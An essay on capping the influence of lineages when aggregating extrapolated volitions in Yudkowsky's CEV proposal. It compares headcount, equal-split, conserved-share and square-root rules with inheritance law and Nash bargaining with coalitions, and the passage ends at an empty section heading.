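# Weighting extrapolated volitions by lineage instead of by individual

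## Extrapolated volition and the problem of counting people

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. The term comes from the debate about what goal to give a very capable artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of humanity agree on, an approach known as CEV. In its usual version every living person counts equally, so the outcome depends on how many people hold each view, and anyone able to produce large numbers of like-minded people could steer it. One possible remedy is a lineage cap, which limits the combined influence of all those who share a founder or a design, however many of them there are.

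Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains extrapolation with the example of a guest who asks for orange juice. The host finds lemonade in the refrigerator but no orange juice, and brings the lemonade, expecting that the guest would have asked for it had they known what was there. The host has extrapolated the guest's volition, though only a short way. Now suppose that several guests are thirsty and the host can carry only one jug. The host has to decide whose wishes to consult (the extrapolation base, in CEV) and how much each guest's wish counts (that guest's weight). If everyone has weight 1 and one guest brings twenty cousins who want lemonade, the host will probably bring lemonade.

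Yudkowsky wanted CEV to weigh the strength and clarity of a wish as well as the number of people who actively share it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. He also made it easier to block an action than to bring one about. He intended CEV only as a starting procedure, which could produce a better procedure with a different rule about who counts.

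### Why every living person, and why equally

Yudkowsky held that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He would listen to anyone's advice about how to divide the votes only after deleting the adviser's own name from it. His example was Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. The test rules out "give everything to Dennis" but allows "count everyone equally." Yudkowsky also disliked weighting people by wisdom or kindness, because the programmers would have to define those words, which he regarded as taking over the world by proxy.

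The no-names test prevents open favouritism but doesn't settle what the unit of counting should be. "Give each family the same total weight" contains no names, so it passes as easily as the headcount rule, which gives every individual a weight of 1.

Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight. A team that planned to extrapolate only its own members would give everybody else a reason to stop it or to build their own system first. He imagined programmers from al-Qaeda building such a system, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what useful advice he and they could give each other. They could not expect him to extrapolate only Muslims, and he could not expect them to leave Muslims out, but each could advise the other to include everyone.

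Arbital adds an argument from simplicity. "The people who are still alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. It includes everyone in the present political process. The dead cannot object to being left out, and if the living would on reflection want to honour the wishes of the physicist Leo Szilard, their extrapolated volitions can do so. Much the same applies to animals. Very young children and uncontacted tribes are included, with the same weight as everyone else. They have no say over the project, but they will have to live in the resulting future, and it would be shabby to ignore them.

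A commenter under the Arbital article doubted that any boundary stands out so clearly and listed some alternatives. Alice wants equal weight for each living person. Bob would include every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence in the world. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Her position is the most relevant to lineage caps. The headcount rule already includes her existing children, but her own rule would add descendants not yet born, so a large family might outweigh a childless neighbour many times over.

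The same commenter also criticized the argument about conflict. If the aim is to keep people from fighting over the project, it would be natural to give each of them enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal weighting gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved too little influence for that. The objection is valid. As the commenter granted, enormous wealth might reconcile people who only want a happy, normal life, but many people also care about the wider world, and those wishes compete for resources. The powerful would have to accept equal weight mostly because it is fair.

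### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

All these rules assume that nobody will tamper with the number of people. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a very short story on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai imagined somebody who does. In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute (the name of Yudkowsky's organisation in 2010), which plans to run CEV in a week's time. He can scan a brain to make an upload, a working software copy of the person's mind, but his uploads run too slowly to help him catch up.

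He realises that he may not have to. CEV gives equal weight to all of humanity, and surely uploads count as human. His storage holds only a few hundred of them, so he turns to compression. A trillion identical copies take up little more room than one, because the archive stores their common content only once. But CEV might treat identical copies as a single individual, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, and the trillion just fits.

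If there are *n* copies and *P* other people, the copies hold *n*/(*n* + *P*) of the total weight. If *P* is about 8.3 billion, today's world population, a trillion copies hold 99.2 percent. Three hundred uploads, stored without compression, would have given Dr. Evil about one part in 28 million of the weight. He needs about 8.3 billion copies to match the rest of humanity and about 820 billion to reach 99 percent.

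Some readers still doubted that the plan would work. dclayh pointed out that if every copy wants to rule the world himself, all the others will oppose him. JoshuaZ, answering the same objection elsewhere in the thread, noted that the objection fails if the copies would be content for *a* Dr. Evil to rule, or if they want the world destroyed. Extra beings add influence only to the extent that they want the same thing and still want it after extrapolation.

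Wei Dai had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, is seriously wrong, and he did not think a simple patch would fix the problem in the story. Preference utilitarianism and CEV both hold that people should get what they want and that each individual's wants deserve equal weight, and the trick exploits both principles. Carl Shulman added that a similar problem arises in hedonic utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and pain, and in any other procedure that counts people. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the forum's reference page, lists two main problems with CEV, which are that it would be very difficult to build and that human values may not converge. The counting problem is separate from these and would remain even if CEV were engineered perfectly.

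### How fast a family could do the same

Parents also make new people, though much more slowly, and often pass on some of their values. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a founder with a thousand children, all in complete agreement, would have about one part in eight million of the total weight.

Families threaten the headcount rule only through compounding growth. If every member of a line has ten children with a partner from outside it, the tenth generation numbers ten billion, more than today's world population. That takes 250 to 300 years at 25 to 30 years per generation, and reaching the trillion that Dr. Evil produces within a week takes two more generations. The growth rate matters far more than the founder's own fertility. A founder who has a thousand children instead of ten saves only two generations, because the ordinary line has a thousand members in its third generation.

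A lineage could influence the outcome before it had a majority, since a determined 10 percent may be able to block 60 percent who care only a little. This makes little difference if the lineage grows tenfold each generation, because it reaches a tenth of the total just one generation before it passes half.

Ten children each for ten generations is an extreme assumption. A line that doubles every generation would take 33 generations, or 800 to 1,000 years, to match today's population. The line also has to grow faster than the rest of humanity. If it multiplies by *g* per generation and everyone else by *r*, the ratio between the two changes by a factor of *g*/*r* each generation, so if both double, the line's share of the population stays the same. After so many centuries, few of the descendants would probably still think as the founder did.

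Pregnancy is the tightest constraint, but artificial wombs could shorten the wait because a founder would no longer need a generation of daughters to grow up. Newborns carry full weight, so the wait would fall from a quarter of a century to nine months. In the 2010 thread, NancyLebovitz suggested that counting only people who grew in a human womb would be enough of a bottleneck, but conceded that artificial wombs, or gestation in other animals, would make such a rule politically awkward.

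A million artificial wombs, each delivering a child every nine months, would produce about 1.3 million children a year and take more than 6,000 years to produce 8.3 billion. To do it in a decade, a founder would need over 600 million wombs, as well as people to raise the children. Uploads need no pregnancy or childhood, so copying that many might take an afternoon. A cap on uploads therefore guards against much faster growth than a cap on ordinary families, which would need centuries to reach that number.

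### Whether earlier growth was any more legitimate

An obvious defence is to fix the base at a date before anyone could have planned the trick. In the same thread, Blueberry proposed starting with naturally born, non-uploaded adults, perhaps only those born before 2005, and letting their CEV decide whom to admit next. The first round requires caution because mistakes there may be permanent. If ten trillion copies were included, they would outvote any attempt to remove them.

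Another reader agreed that one could use the population of, say, the year 2000, but wondered why that would be fair. It would give more weight to groups that reproduced more than others between 1900 and 2000, and using the population of 1900 raises the same question about the century before. The reader could not see why the increase Dr. Evil achieves for his descendants is less legitimate than those earlier gains. Roko remarked that differences in reproduction are also shifting the mix of values in today's populations.

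Gunnar_Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil stuffs the count on purpose, and that society generally distinguishes between intended and unintended effects. This distinction handles Dr. Evil, but not a case that another commenter had described, in which a scientist who knows nothing about CEV copies himself into trillions of branches, each examining one hypothesis, and the count happens to take place while he is at work. He defrauds nobody, but the rest of humanity still loses its influence. Most parents of large families are like the scientist, not Dr. Evil, so a rule against deliberate stuffing would not affect them, whereas a lineage cap would, because it applies regardless of the founder's motives.

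Jiro objected by pointing to a population that had been reduced rather than enlarged. Rome wiped out the Carthaginians, and nobody proposes adding a couple of million of them to the calculation to compensate. If we accept a population reduced by mass murder as a base, it is hard to see why we should reject one enlarged by mass uploading. Gunnar_Zarncke replied that Rome had no intention of rigging CEV, and that the deeds of distant ancestors stop counting as collective memory fades. The second point is troubling because it would let Dr. Evil keep the influence he gained if he waited long enough.

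Gunnar_Zarncke's comparison with inheritance is more useful. A rich ancestor leaves a fortune to all living relatives equally, and some of them later have children. Under a simple bequest, those children can draw only on their own parent's share, while under a family trust they may benefit equally with everyone else. The parent commits no fraud in either case. The terms of the will determine whether a new child divides the branch's share or enlarges it. The headcount rule works like the trust for every child born before the count.

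## What a lineage cap is and how a bounded weight can be shared

A lineage cap works more like the simple bequest, because once a founder's descendants have reached their limit, any weight given to a new member is taken from relatives.

To state this exactly, sort everyone in the extrapolation base into lineages, with each person in exactly one. If a lineage has *n* living members with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, a cap of *C* requires that

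*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ ≤ *C*

however large *n* becomes. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling everybody's weight leaves each person's share of the whole unchanged. It is convenient to give a person who is alone in their lineage a weight of 1. A cap of 10 then means that a founder's line can never count for more than ten people without relatives.

The inequality limits the sum of the members' weights but doesn't specify how they divide it. It also assumes that everyone belongs to one lineage, which is false for anyone whose parents come from different families. In the examples here, each child has a single parent, as a clone or copy would.

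### Equal weight, bounded families and free reproduction

No rule can meet three conditions that many people would like a fair count to meet: every person has the same weight, no founder's line can exceed a fixed total *C*, and people may have as many children as they like. If everyone has the same positive weight *w*, a line of *n* members has a total weight of *nw*, which exceeds *C* once *n* exceeds *C*/*w*. With a weight of 1 each and a cap of 10, a line exceeds the cap when it gains an eleventh member.

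Lowering everyone's weight equally can satisfy a fixed cap on a line's total weight without reducing the line's relative influence. Suppose the cap is 10 and the largest line has a thousand members. If every person on Earth gets a weight of 1/100, no line exceeds the cap, but the largest line still counts for a thousand times as much as a person without relatives. Stating the cap as a share of the world total prevents this. If *P* people live outside the line and its share may not exceed *s*, equal weights break the limit once the line has more than *sP*/(1 − *s*) members. For a limit of 1 percent and 8.3 billion people outside the line, that is about 84 million.

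The headcount rule keeps equal weights and free reproduction but gives up the bound. Limiting births or copies would keep equal weights and the bound but give up free reproduction. Commenters discussed such limits under *Ideas wanted*, a forum post in which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, asked how democracy might work among uploads. One argued that giving every copy a vote would force the state to license copying, which would lead to either a majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed. Another would still have banned copying, fearing that one man who really liked himself would turn all available matter into copies of himself. A third disliked the ban because there is a limit to how happy seven billion people can be made.

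Under a lineage cap, individuals do not all have equal weight. Each member of a large enough line counts for less than 1, and under most versions this weight falls further whenever the line grows, an effect called dilution.

### Equal splits and thresholds

The simplest division gives each of a lineage's *n* members a weight of *C*/*n*. A person without relatives is a lineage of one and gets all of *C*. Under this rule, raising *C* raises every lineage's weight equally and has no effect, so we may as well set it at 1. Every lineage then has the same total weight, whatever its size, and each birth slightly reduces every relative's weight.

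Giving each lineage a total weight of one affects more people than Dr. Evil. Two sisters with no other relatives get half a weight each, although nobody would suspect them of seeking power. A threshold cap, *C*, avoids this by reducing weights only in lineages with more than *C* members. In a lineage of *n* people, each member has a weight of 1 or *C*/*n*, whichever is smaller. With a cap of 10, a tenth member adds a full weight without reducing anyone else's, while an eleventh adds nothing to the total and lowers each member's weight to 10/11.

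How many people a threshold affects depends on how far back the founder lived. If each person has two children and everyone is still alive, a founder's line has seven members once the grandchildren are born and fifteen once the great-grandchildren are. A cap of 10 would then dilute the weight of each person in an ordinary family. If the founders lived so long ago that every line exceeds the threshold, all lines have a total weight of *C* and the rule becomes an equal split between lines. Anyone proposing a threshold therefore has to choose the number and the starting generation together.

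### A share that divides at each creation

A commenter under *Ideas wanted* proposed a method that doesn't require counting the members of a lineage. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it. When someone makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", the two divide the maker's voting power between them. Copying therefore never increases the total, and each person alive on the starting day founds a lineage capped at 1 vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention a similar arrangement as one possible constitutional response to people who can duplicate themselves.

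The comment describes one copy at a time, which makes a child's share depend on the order of creation. A founder who has one child keeps 1/2 and gives the child 1/2. If a second child follows, the founder splits the remaining half, so the founder and the second child have 1/4 each while the first child still has 1/2. The tenth child gets 1/1,024. To keep siblings equal, the rule has to divide the weight between the parent and all the children at once. A parent who starts with weight *w* and has *c* children then keeps *w*/(*c* + 1), and each child receives the same amount. This requires taking some weight back from the older children whenever a younger one arrives.

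Suppose a founder has four children, and each of the five holds 1/5. If one of the children then has three of her own, she splits her 1/5 with them and they hold 1/20 each, while the founder and the other three children keep their 1/5. Under an equal split, all eight would have 1/8. Because each share is conserved, a birth dilutes only the branch where it happens, and cousins in other branches keep their weight.

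The drawback is that later generations get far less weight than earlier ones. In the line where everyone has ten children, a member of the tenth generation holds one part in 11¹⁰, or about one in 26 billion. The founder, if still alive, holds 1/11, which is about 2.4 billion times as much. Human founders will be long dead by then, but uploaded founders might still be alive.

The commenter proposed the rule for political stability. If copies start out with the opinions of their originals, copying redistributes weight among people who agree, and "the political landscape only moves when someone changes their mind." Another idea in the same discussion was to give new copies votes only after a waiting period, when they would have diverged from the original. Someone replied that people could design copies that don't diverge. A waiting period would stop somebody from making copies just before an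 election and merging with them afterwards, but somebody who made copies early enough would still gain votes. A conserved share avoids this problem because it works whether or not the copies diverge.

Elsewhere in the discussion, somebody suggested that an illegal clone should receive all of its maker's rights and property, leaving the maker with nothing. Another reader asked what would happen to a person who made a hundred clones before anyone intervened. A hundredth of a vote, of the property and of the guaranteed minimum income might be too little to survive on. This is a valid worry about property and income, but much less so about weight in an extrapolation, because people don't need influence to survive. A society could divide votes among copies and still give each copy a full person's share of food.

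### Shrinking series and square roots

Blueberry, whose birth-date cutoff came up earlier, also considered counting people by their distinct hours of experience, to deal with Dr. Evil's nearly identical copies in the thread under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. If someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, makes a copy that has a single hour of its own, the copy adds only 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry saw that enough copies would still outweigh everyone else, and guessed that ten trillion would be enough. That guess is too low, because today's 8.3 billion people, at 300,000 hours each, have about 2.5 quadrillion hours between them, so Dr. Evil would need about 250 times as many copies. The objection still holds, because the copies' total weight has no ceiling.

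Blueberry's next suggestion does have a ceiling. If Dr. Evil wants to destroy the world, his own desire counts in full, his first clone's counts for 1/10, the next clone's for 1/100, and so on. The total never reaches 10/9. In general, if each member counts for a fraction *r* of the one before, *n* members have a total of (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), which stays below 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9, the ceiling is 10. Blueberry meant the discount for people who share a goal, but the same arithmetic works for people who share a founder.

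A series of this kind never lowers a weight that somebody already has. Instead, each newcomer gets a smaller weight than the one before. With a ratio of 1/10, the tenth member of the line has a billionth of the founder's weight. This hardly matters among near-identical copies, since it makes no difference which of them speaks for the rest. Among siblings it would be an extreme form of primogeniture, the custom by which the eldest inherits everything. No choice of ratio removes the problem, because the weights of endlessly many newcomers can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero.

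A gentler option is a square-root rule, which gives a line of *n* members a total weight of √*n*, or 1/√*n* each. A hundredfold increase in numbers then brings only a tenfold increase in influence. The total still grows without limit, so this isn't a cap, but it may restrain large lines enough in practice. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would have a combined weight of one million. If everyone else counted for 1, that would be about 0.012 percent of the total, compared with more than 99 percent under the headcount rule. He would need 69 quintillion copies to match the rest of humanity.

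### Three families under each rule

In a hypothetical world of three families, one founder has a single child, another has four and the third has a thousand, so the families have 2, 5 and 1,001 members. The table shows each family's share of the total weight and the weight of one member of the largest family.

| Rule | Family of 2 | Family of 5 | Family of 1,001 | One member of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
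| Headcount | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.3% | 1 |
| Equal split, cap of 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.001 |
| Threshold cap of 10 | 11.8% | 29.4% | 58.8% | 0.01 |
| Conserved share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.001 |
| Series with ratio 1/10 | 33.1% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 1 for the founder, then 0.1, 0.01 and so on |
| Square root | 4.0% | 6.3% | 89.7% | 0.03 |

The equal split and the conserved share give the same result here only because nobody has grandchildren yet. If the third founder has another thousand children, the largest family's share rises to 99.7 percent under headcount and 92.5 percent under the square root. Under the other four rules, it stays the same to within a rounding error.

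The 58.8 percent share under the threshold cap is so high because the example world contains only 17 units of weight. Among 8.3 billion people, a line with a weight of 10 would have about one part in 830 million. But the inequality between individuals doesn't shrink in a larger world. A member of the smallest family outweighs a member of the largest by 500 to 1 under the equal split, 100 to 1 under the threshold cap and 22 to 1 under the square root.

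The family of five is the best reason to prefer a threshold cap to an equal split. Each member has full weight under the threshold cap but only 1/5 under the equal split. Each member of the family of two has 1/2 under the equal split, even though a founder with four children is no more of a threat than a founder with one.

### Inheritance by branch and by head

Inheritance law also has to divide a fixed amount among a varying number of descendants. Suppose a grandmother outlives both of her children, one of whom left a single child and the other four. The Maine Legislature's *§2-709. Per capita at each generation; per stirpes or by representation* defines two ways to divide her estate among the five grandchildren. Under per stirpes, or by branch, the estate is first divided among her children, including dead children who left descendants. Each child's half then passes down that child's branch,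 so the only child receives 1/2 and each of the other four receives 1/8. Under per capita at each generation, the estate is first divided at the nearest generation with a survivor, which here is the grandchildren's, so each receives 1/5.

A third method is plain per capita division, in which each person takes an equal portion in their own right, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1-2.11 Per capita* (2014). The three methods give different results when survivors belong to different generations. In an example from *Section 2-106. Representation. Uniform Probate Code* (2015), part of a model law for American states, a man has three children, A, B and C. A and B die before him, A leaving three children and B leaving one. C is alive and has two children.

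- Per stirpes, C receives 1/3, B's only child receives 1/3, and A's three children receive 1/9 each.
- Per capita at each generation, C still receives 1/3. The two remaining shares go into a common pool, from which the four children of A and B take 1/6 each.
- If the man had left everything to his living descendants per capita, seven people would take 1/7 each, including C's two children, who receive nothing under the other methods while C is alive.

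Per capita division corresponds to the equal split, and division per stirpes to the conserved share. The equal split applies the headcount rule within a lineage, so one branch can swamp its cousins as Dr. Evil swamped the world. Suppose that one of the thousand children in the largest family has 9,000 children of her own. Her branch then holds 90 percent of the lineage's weight under an equal split, but still only 1/1,001 under a conserved share. Anyone who thinks it unfair for a fast-growing family to swamp its neighbours should probably also object when a fast-growing branch swamps its cousins, and only the conserved share prevents both.

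Most people who make wills seem to see it differently. The comment on *Section 2-106. Representation. Uniform Probate Code* defends division per capita at each generation because it always provides "equal shares to those equally related". It cites a 1988 survey of client preferences by members of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel. Of 761 responses, 71.1 percent favoured that system and 19.1 percent favoured division per stirpes. The model law's older system, chosen by 9.2 percent, also begins at the nearest generation with a survivor but then passes each dead person's share down their own branch.

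The survey is weak evidence about lineage caps because it concerned money passing within one family, to relatives whom the client may well have loved equally, not how much one family should have compared with another. It does suggest that many people would find a conserved share unfair to cousins from large branches. Someone who agrees could cap each lineage and split its weight equally among its members, accepting that branches might then compete.

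Under the conserved share, parents divide their weight with their children while still alive. Inheritance law differs, because a grandchild with a living parent usually receives nothing. That is reasonable for money, which the parent can spend on the child. But the child has an extrapolated volition of its own, so applying the same rule to weight would wrongly exclude most young people from the base.

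The legal labels are also unreliable. The comment on *Section 2-709. Representation; Per Capita at Each Generation; Per Stirpes* (2015), another part of the model law, starts a per stirpes division with the children, even if none of them survives. Under New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Estates, Powers & Trusts Law Section 1-2.14*, the division starts at the nearest generation with a survivor, so the grandmother's five grandchildren would take 1/5 each. A cap defined only as sharing "by family" would invite the same confusion.

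### What happens to a weight at death

CEV does not extrapolate the dead, so a capped rule must specify what happens to a person's weight if they die before the count. The weight disappears under the headcount rule. Under an equal split, the survivors absorb it, so the last living member of a line holds all of *C*. Survivors also absorb it under a threshold cap while the line has more than *C* members. Once the line has *C* members or fewer, each death reduces its total by 1.

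Keeping a lineage's total weight constant requires an explicit rule for what happens to a person's weight when they die. Letting it lapse is the simplest option, but it favours large families. A parent who shares equally with one child passes on half, and the other half lapses when the parent dies. After ten generations of only children, the living generation has 1/1,024 of the founder's weight. A line with ten children per parent loses 1/11 each generation and has 39 percent left after ten. The larger line would outweigh the other by nearly 400 to 1, although both founders started with a weight of 1.

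Passing the weight to the dead person's children is better because it keeps the line's total at 1 while the line has living members. If somebody dies childless, the weight can go to the nearest surviving branches of the same line. The Maine Legislature's statute similarly leaves out of the division any dead descendant who left no surviving descendants. The weight must not leave the lineage, because if people could bequeath it to anyone, a popular or wealthy founder could collect weights from strangers and exceed the cap without having any children.

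If a rule pools shares across branches, an heir can sometimes increase their branch's share by refusing an inheritance. In another example from *Section 2-106. Representation. Uniform Probate Code*, a man leaves a living child, A, who has two children, and one grandchild by a dead child, B. A and B's child are due half each, but A formally refuses the inheritance. If the law then divided the whole estate as if A had died first, the three grandchildren would take 1/3 each, and the share of A's side of the family would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The actual rule passes on only A's own half, so A's children receive 1/4 each and B's child keeps 1/2. A lineage that pooled weights by generation would need the same safeguard, or members could resign their weight to enlarge their own branch's share.

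### Birth-date cutoffs and weighting by contribution

A birth-date cutoff like Blueberry's gives a weight of 1 to everyone born before the cutoff and 0 to everyone else. It also prevents a family from gaining weight later, but it fixes each family's weight according to its size on the chosen day. The thousand children in the example would have a combined weight of 1,000 if they were born before the cutoff and none if they were born after it. A cap counted from their parent would give them the same combined weight in both cases.

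If the conserved share begins on the date of the cutoff, both methods give each person then alive a weight of 1. The cutoff leaves that weight with the person alone, at least until the first group's CEV admits others, while the conserved share gives part of it to later children immediately. The conserved share is therefore better for people born later, but it does no more than the cutoff to correct differences in family size that already exist on the starting date, which would require tracing lineages from an earlier founder.

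Weighting by contribution ties people's influence to what they own, have done or could withhold. As Wei Dai recalled in the 2010 thread, Roko had suggested that a project might have to weight volitions by geopolitical power if major governments became involved. Under such a rule, a founder gains no influence from having a thousand penniless children. One rich heir, however, may have more influence than the population of a continent. A fortune, like a conserved share, gets smaller when heirs divide it, but people can also add to it, so a family that keeps doing so has no upper limit on its influence. A lineage cap instead depends only on descent. By Wei Dai's account, Yudkowsky was "vehemently against" any unequal weighting in CEV, which would rule out both a lineage cap and Roko's proposal.

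## What a cap does under different ways of combining volitions

Weights have no effect until some rule turns the weighted volitions into a decision, and a cap that protects a minority under one rule may not help it under another. Suppose a hermit and a family of nine have to divide a valley. The hermit wants wilderness, and the family members all want orchards. Each of them cares about the total area of orchard, whoever owns it. The hermit has a weight of 1 and the family has 9 under the headcount rule, while each side has 1 under an equal split.

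### Adding up utilities

A person's utility is a number that represents how much they want an outcome. The simplest rule multiplies each person's utility by their weight, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. If utility rises in proportion to area, each hectare of orchard adds 9 and each hectare of wilderness adds 1, so the family gets the whole valley. With a threshold cap of 5, the family would still outweigh the hermit and get everything. If the family and the hermit had equal weight, every division of the valley would have the same total, so the rule could not choose between them.

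Results are less extreme if each side values its first hectare more than its hundredth. If utility follows the square root of area, the two sides' shares are proportional to the squares of their weights. The family then gets 99 percent of the land under headcount, 96 percent with a cap of 5 and half under an equal split.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. He proved in the 1950s that if a group and its members all choose consistently between gambles, and the group follows any preference that everyone shares, then the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a lineage cap and the headcount rule are both extra premises.

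A cap on weights also means little until something fixes the scale of each agent's utilities. If we multiply all of the hermit's utilities by ten, he makes the same choices but counts ten times as much in the sum. Without a fixed scale, a founder could have one descendant with enormously strong preferences instead of a thousand ordinary ones. Some methods solve this by giving each agent an equal say, however strong its preferences appear. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind, and that these methods ignore the emotions by which we normally judge how strongly somebody wants something. They also doubt that powerful parties would accept a rule that gives them no more weight than powerless ones. Weights could instead come from bargaining, but they think this comes "perilously close" to might makes right.

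### Multiplying gains

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution avoids the problem of scale by multiplying people's gains instead of adding them. A person's gain is their utility from an outcome minus their utility if the talks fail, and the solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

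Numbers still matter, though. Let the hermit's share of the valley be *x* and let the family have *n* members, each of whom values the whole of the family's share, 1 − *x*. If nobody gets anything when talks fail and utility is proportional to area, the product is

*x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ

which is largest when 1 − *x* = *nx*, so that *x* = 1/(*n* + 1). The family gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the valley, which is 90 percent for nine relatives and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

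Under this rule, each person's weight is the exponent on their gain. If we raise each relative's gain to the power 1/*n*, the *n* factors combine into a single factor of 1 − *x*, and the product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest at an even split. If the family's exponents add up to *C* instead, the family gets *C*/(*C* + 1) of the valley, which is five sixths with a cap of 5. Each side's share of the valley equals its share of the total weight, so a threshold cap helps the hermit here, although it didn't help when we added up utilities proportional to area.

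Equal weights don't guarantee equal shares. If the hermit's utility follows the square root of area while the relatives' utility is proportional to it, he gets only a third of the valley under equal weights, because each extra hectare matters less to him as his share grows. A founder under a cap might therefore still gain by having descendants whose desire for more doesn't diminish as they get more.

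Exponents correspond exactly to numbers of people. Nash's symmetry axiom requires that people in identical positions receive identical amounts. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai 1977) shows that the two-person solutions satisfying Nash's other axioms but not symmetry are precisely the ones that result from applying his ordinary solution to a bargain with replicated players. A person with an exponent of 2 does as well as two copies of that person with an exponent of 1 each. In the valley, giving each of the nine relatives an exponent of 1/9 has the same effect as leaving theirs at 1 and adding eight copies of the hermit.

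A review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) describes a related observation by Kalai as a drawback of the Nash solution, because a player can often get more by pretending to have copies. Dr. Evil's copies would be real, but the effect on everyone else would be the same.

### The assumption behind the exponents

Economists arrived at the exponent of 1/*n* while studying unions, political parties and other groups that bargain as blocs. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, proposed a solution for such groups, and Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, worked out which assumptions single it out. One set has five:

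- The outcome wastes nothing.
- Changing the units of anyone's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.
- Members of the same group who are in identical positions get the same amount.
- When the parties simply divide a fixed amount, each group gets the same total.

Nash's ordinary solution satisfies the first four assumptions and fails only the last, that groups, not individuals, should get equal totals. Anyone who accepts the first four but wants an equal split between lineages therefore has to defend that last assumption.

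Bergantiños and colleagues also describe a negotiation in which a lottery picks one group, with equal chances, and then one member of that group, who proposes a division. If anybody rejects it, the talks either start again or collapse. As the risk of collapse approaches zero, the result approaches the same solution, with exponents of 1/*n*. In the valley, the hermit would propose half the time and each relative one time in eighteen.

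Chae and Heidhues derived the solution partly from the assumption that if all members of a group are alike, each should get the same result as if one of them bargained for the whole group. This is plausible for Dr. Evil's copies, since any of them could bargain for the rest, but less so for a human family, whose members may disagree about almost everything.

In these models, each person cares only about their own share, which affects how fair a cap looks. If the nine relatives want separate plots instead of one big orchard, Nash's ordinary solution gives each of the ten people a tenth of the valley, which looks fair. An equal split between lineages gives the hermit half and each relative an eighteenth. The case for a cap is much stronger when the relatives share a goal, because without a cap each of them enjoys 90 percent of the valley in the form they want and the hermit enjoys only 10 percent.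 The wishes that matter most in CEV may well be shared goals, since many concern the world as a whole, but a cap would also apply to people's wishes for their own food and housing.

In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derived a family of solutions from different axioms. In these solutions, a group with *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, for some constant α of at least 0. An α of 1 gives the headcount rule, 0 gives every lineage equal power, and 1/2 gives the square-root rule. The family of nine would have a power of 9, 1 or 3 respectively, against the hermit's 1. The axioms don't determine α, so the choice between a headcount and a cap again has to be made on other grounds.

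### The joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can lose by bargaining as a group. If three people divide a dollar by Nash's solution and value money equally, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as a single party, that party gets half, so each of them gets a quarter. This is the joint-bargaining paradox, and it is surprising because people usually form coalitions to become stronger. Chae and Heidhues attributed the loss to the coalition's members giving up several "rights to talk" and getting one in return.

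Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example with three players dividing money. One player's utility is proportional to money, while the other two are more cautious and their utility follows its square root. If all three bargain separately, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the two cautious players send one representative, they get only 1/3 between them. But Imai argues that coalition members could instead keep their separate seats and sign a contract to share what they win. In the example, a suitable contract raises the pair's total to 2/3, because it makes one of them a tougher negotiator.

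A lineage cap forces a family into the kind of merger that Harsanyi found disadvantageous to its members. A large family free to choose would keep its separate seats, so it is hard to defend a cap by claiming that every lineage would accept it out of self-interest. The defence has to rest on how the family's size affects outsiders.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, removes the paradox by making a group's chance of having its proposal put forward proportional to its size. In a three-person example, two players expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately, 1.125 if they merge and share one right to talk, and 1.167 if they merge and keep both rights.

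This solution brings back the problem that caps are meant to solve. Vidal-Puga considers two people who can earn one unit only by cooperating, and who would split it equally. A third person, who contributes nothing, then joins the second. Vidal-Puga's formula now gives the first person 1/3, the second 7/12 and the newcomer 1/12. The second person has gained 1/12 by recruiting the newcomer, and the first has lost 1/6. Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result on the ground that people who contribute nothing may still have bargaining power, but a founder with a thousand children could make the same argument.

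Group size can also stop mattering without an explicit cap. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, where a proposal needs the support of a certain majority within each group. A group's total does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires. A small lineage that requires a very large majority could therefore receive more than a large lineage that requires a smaller one.

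### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

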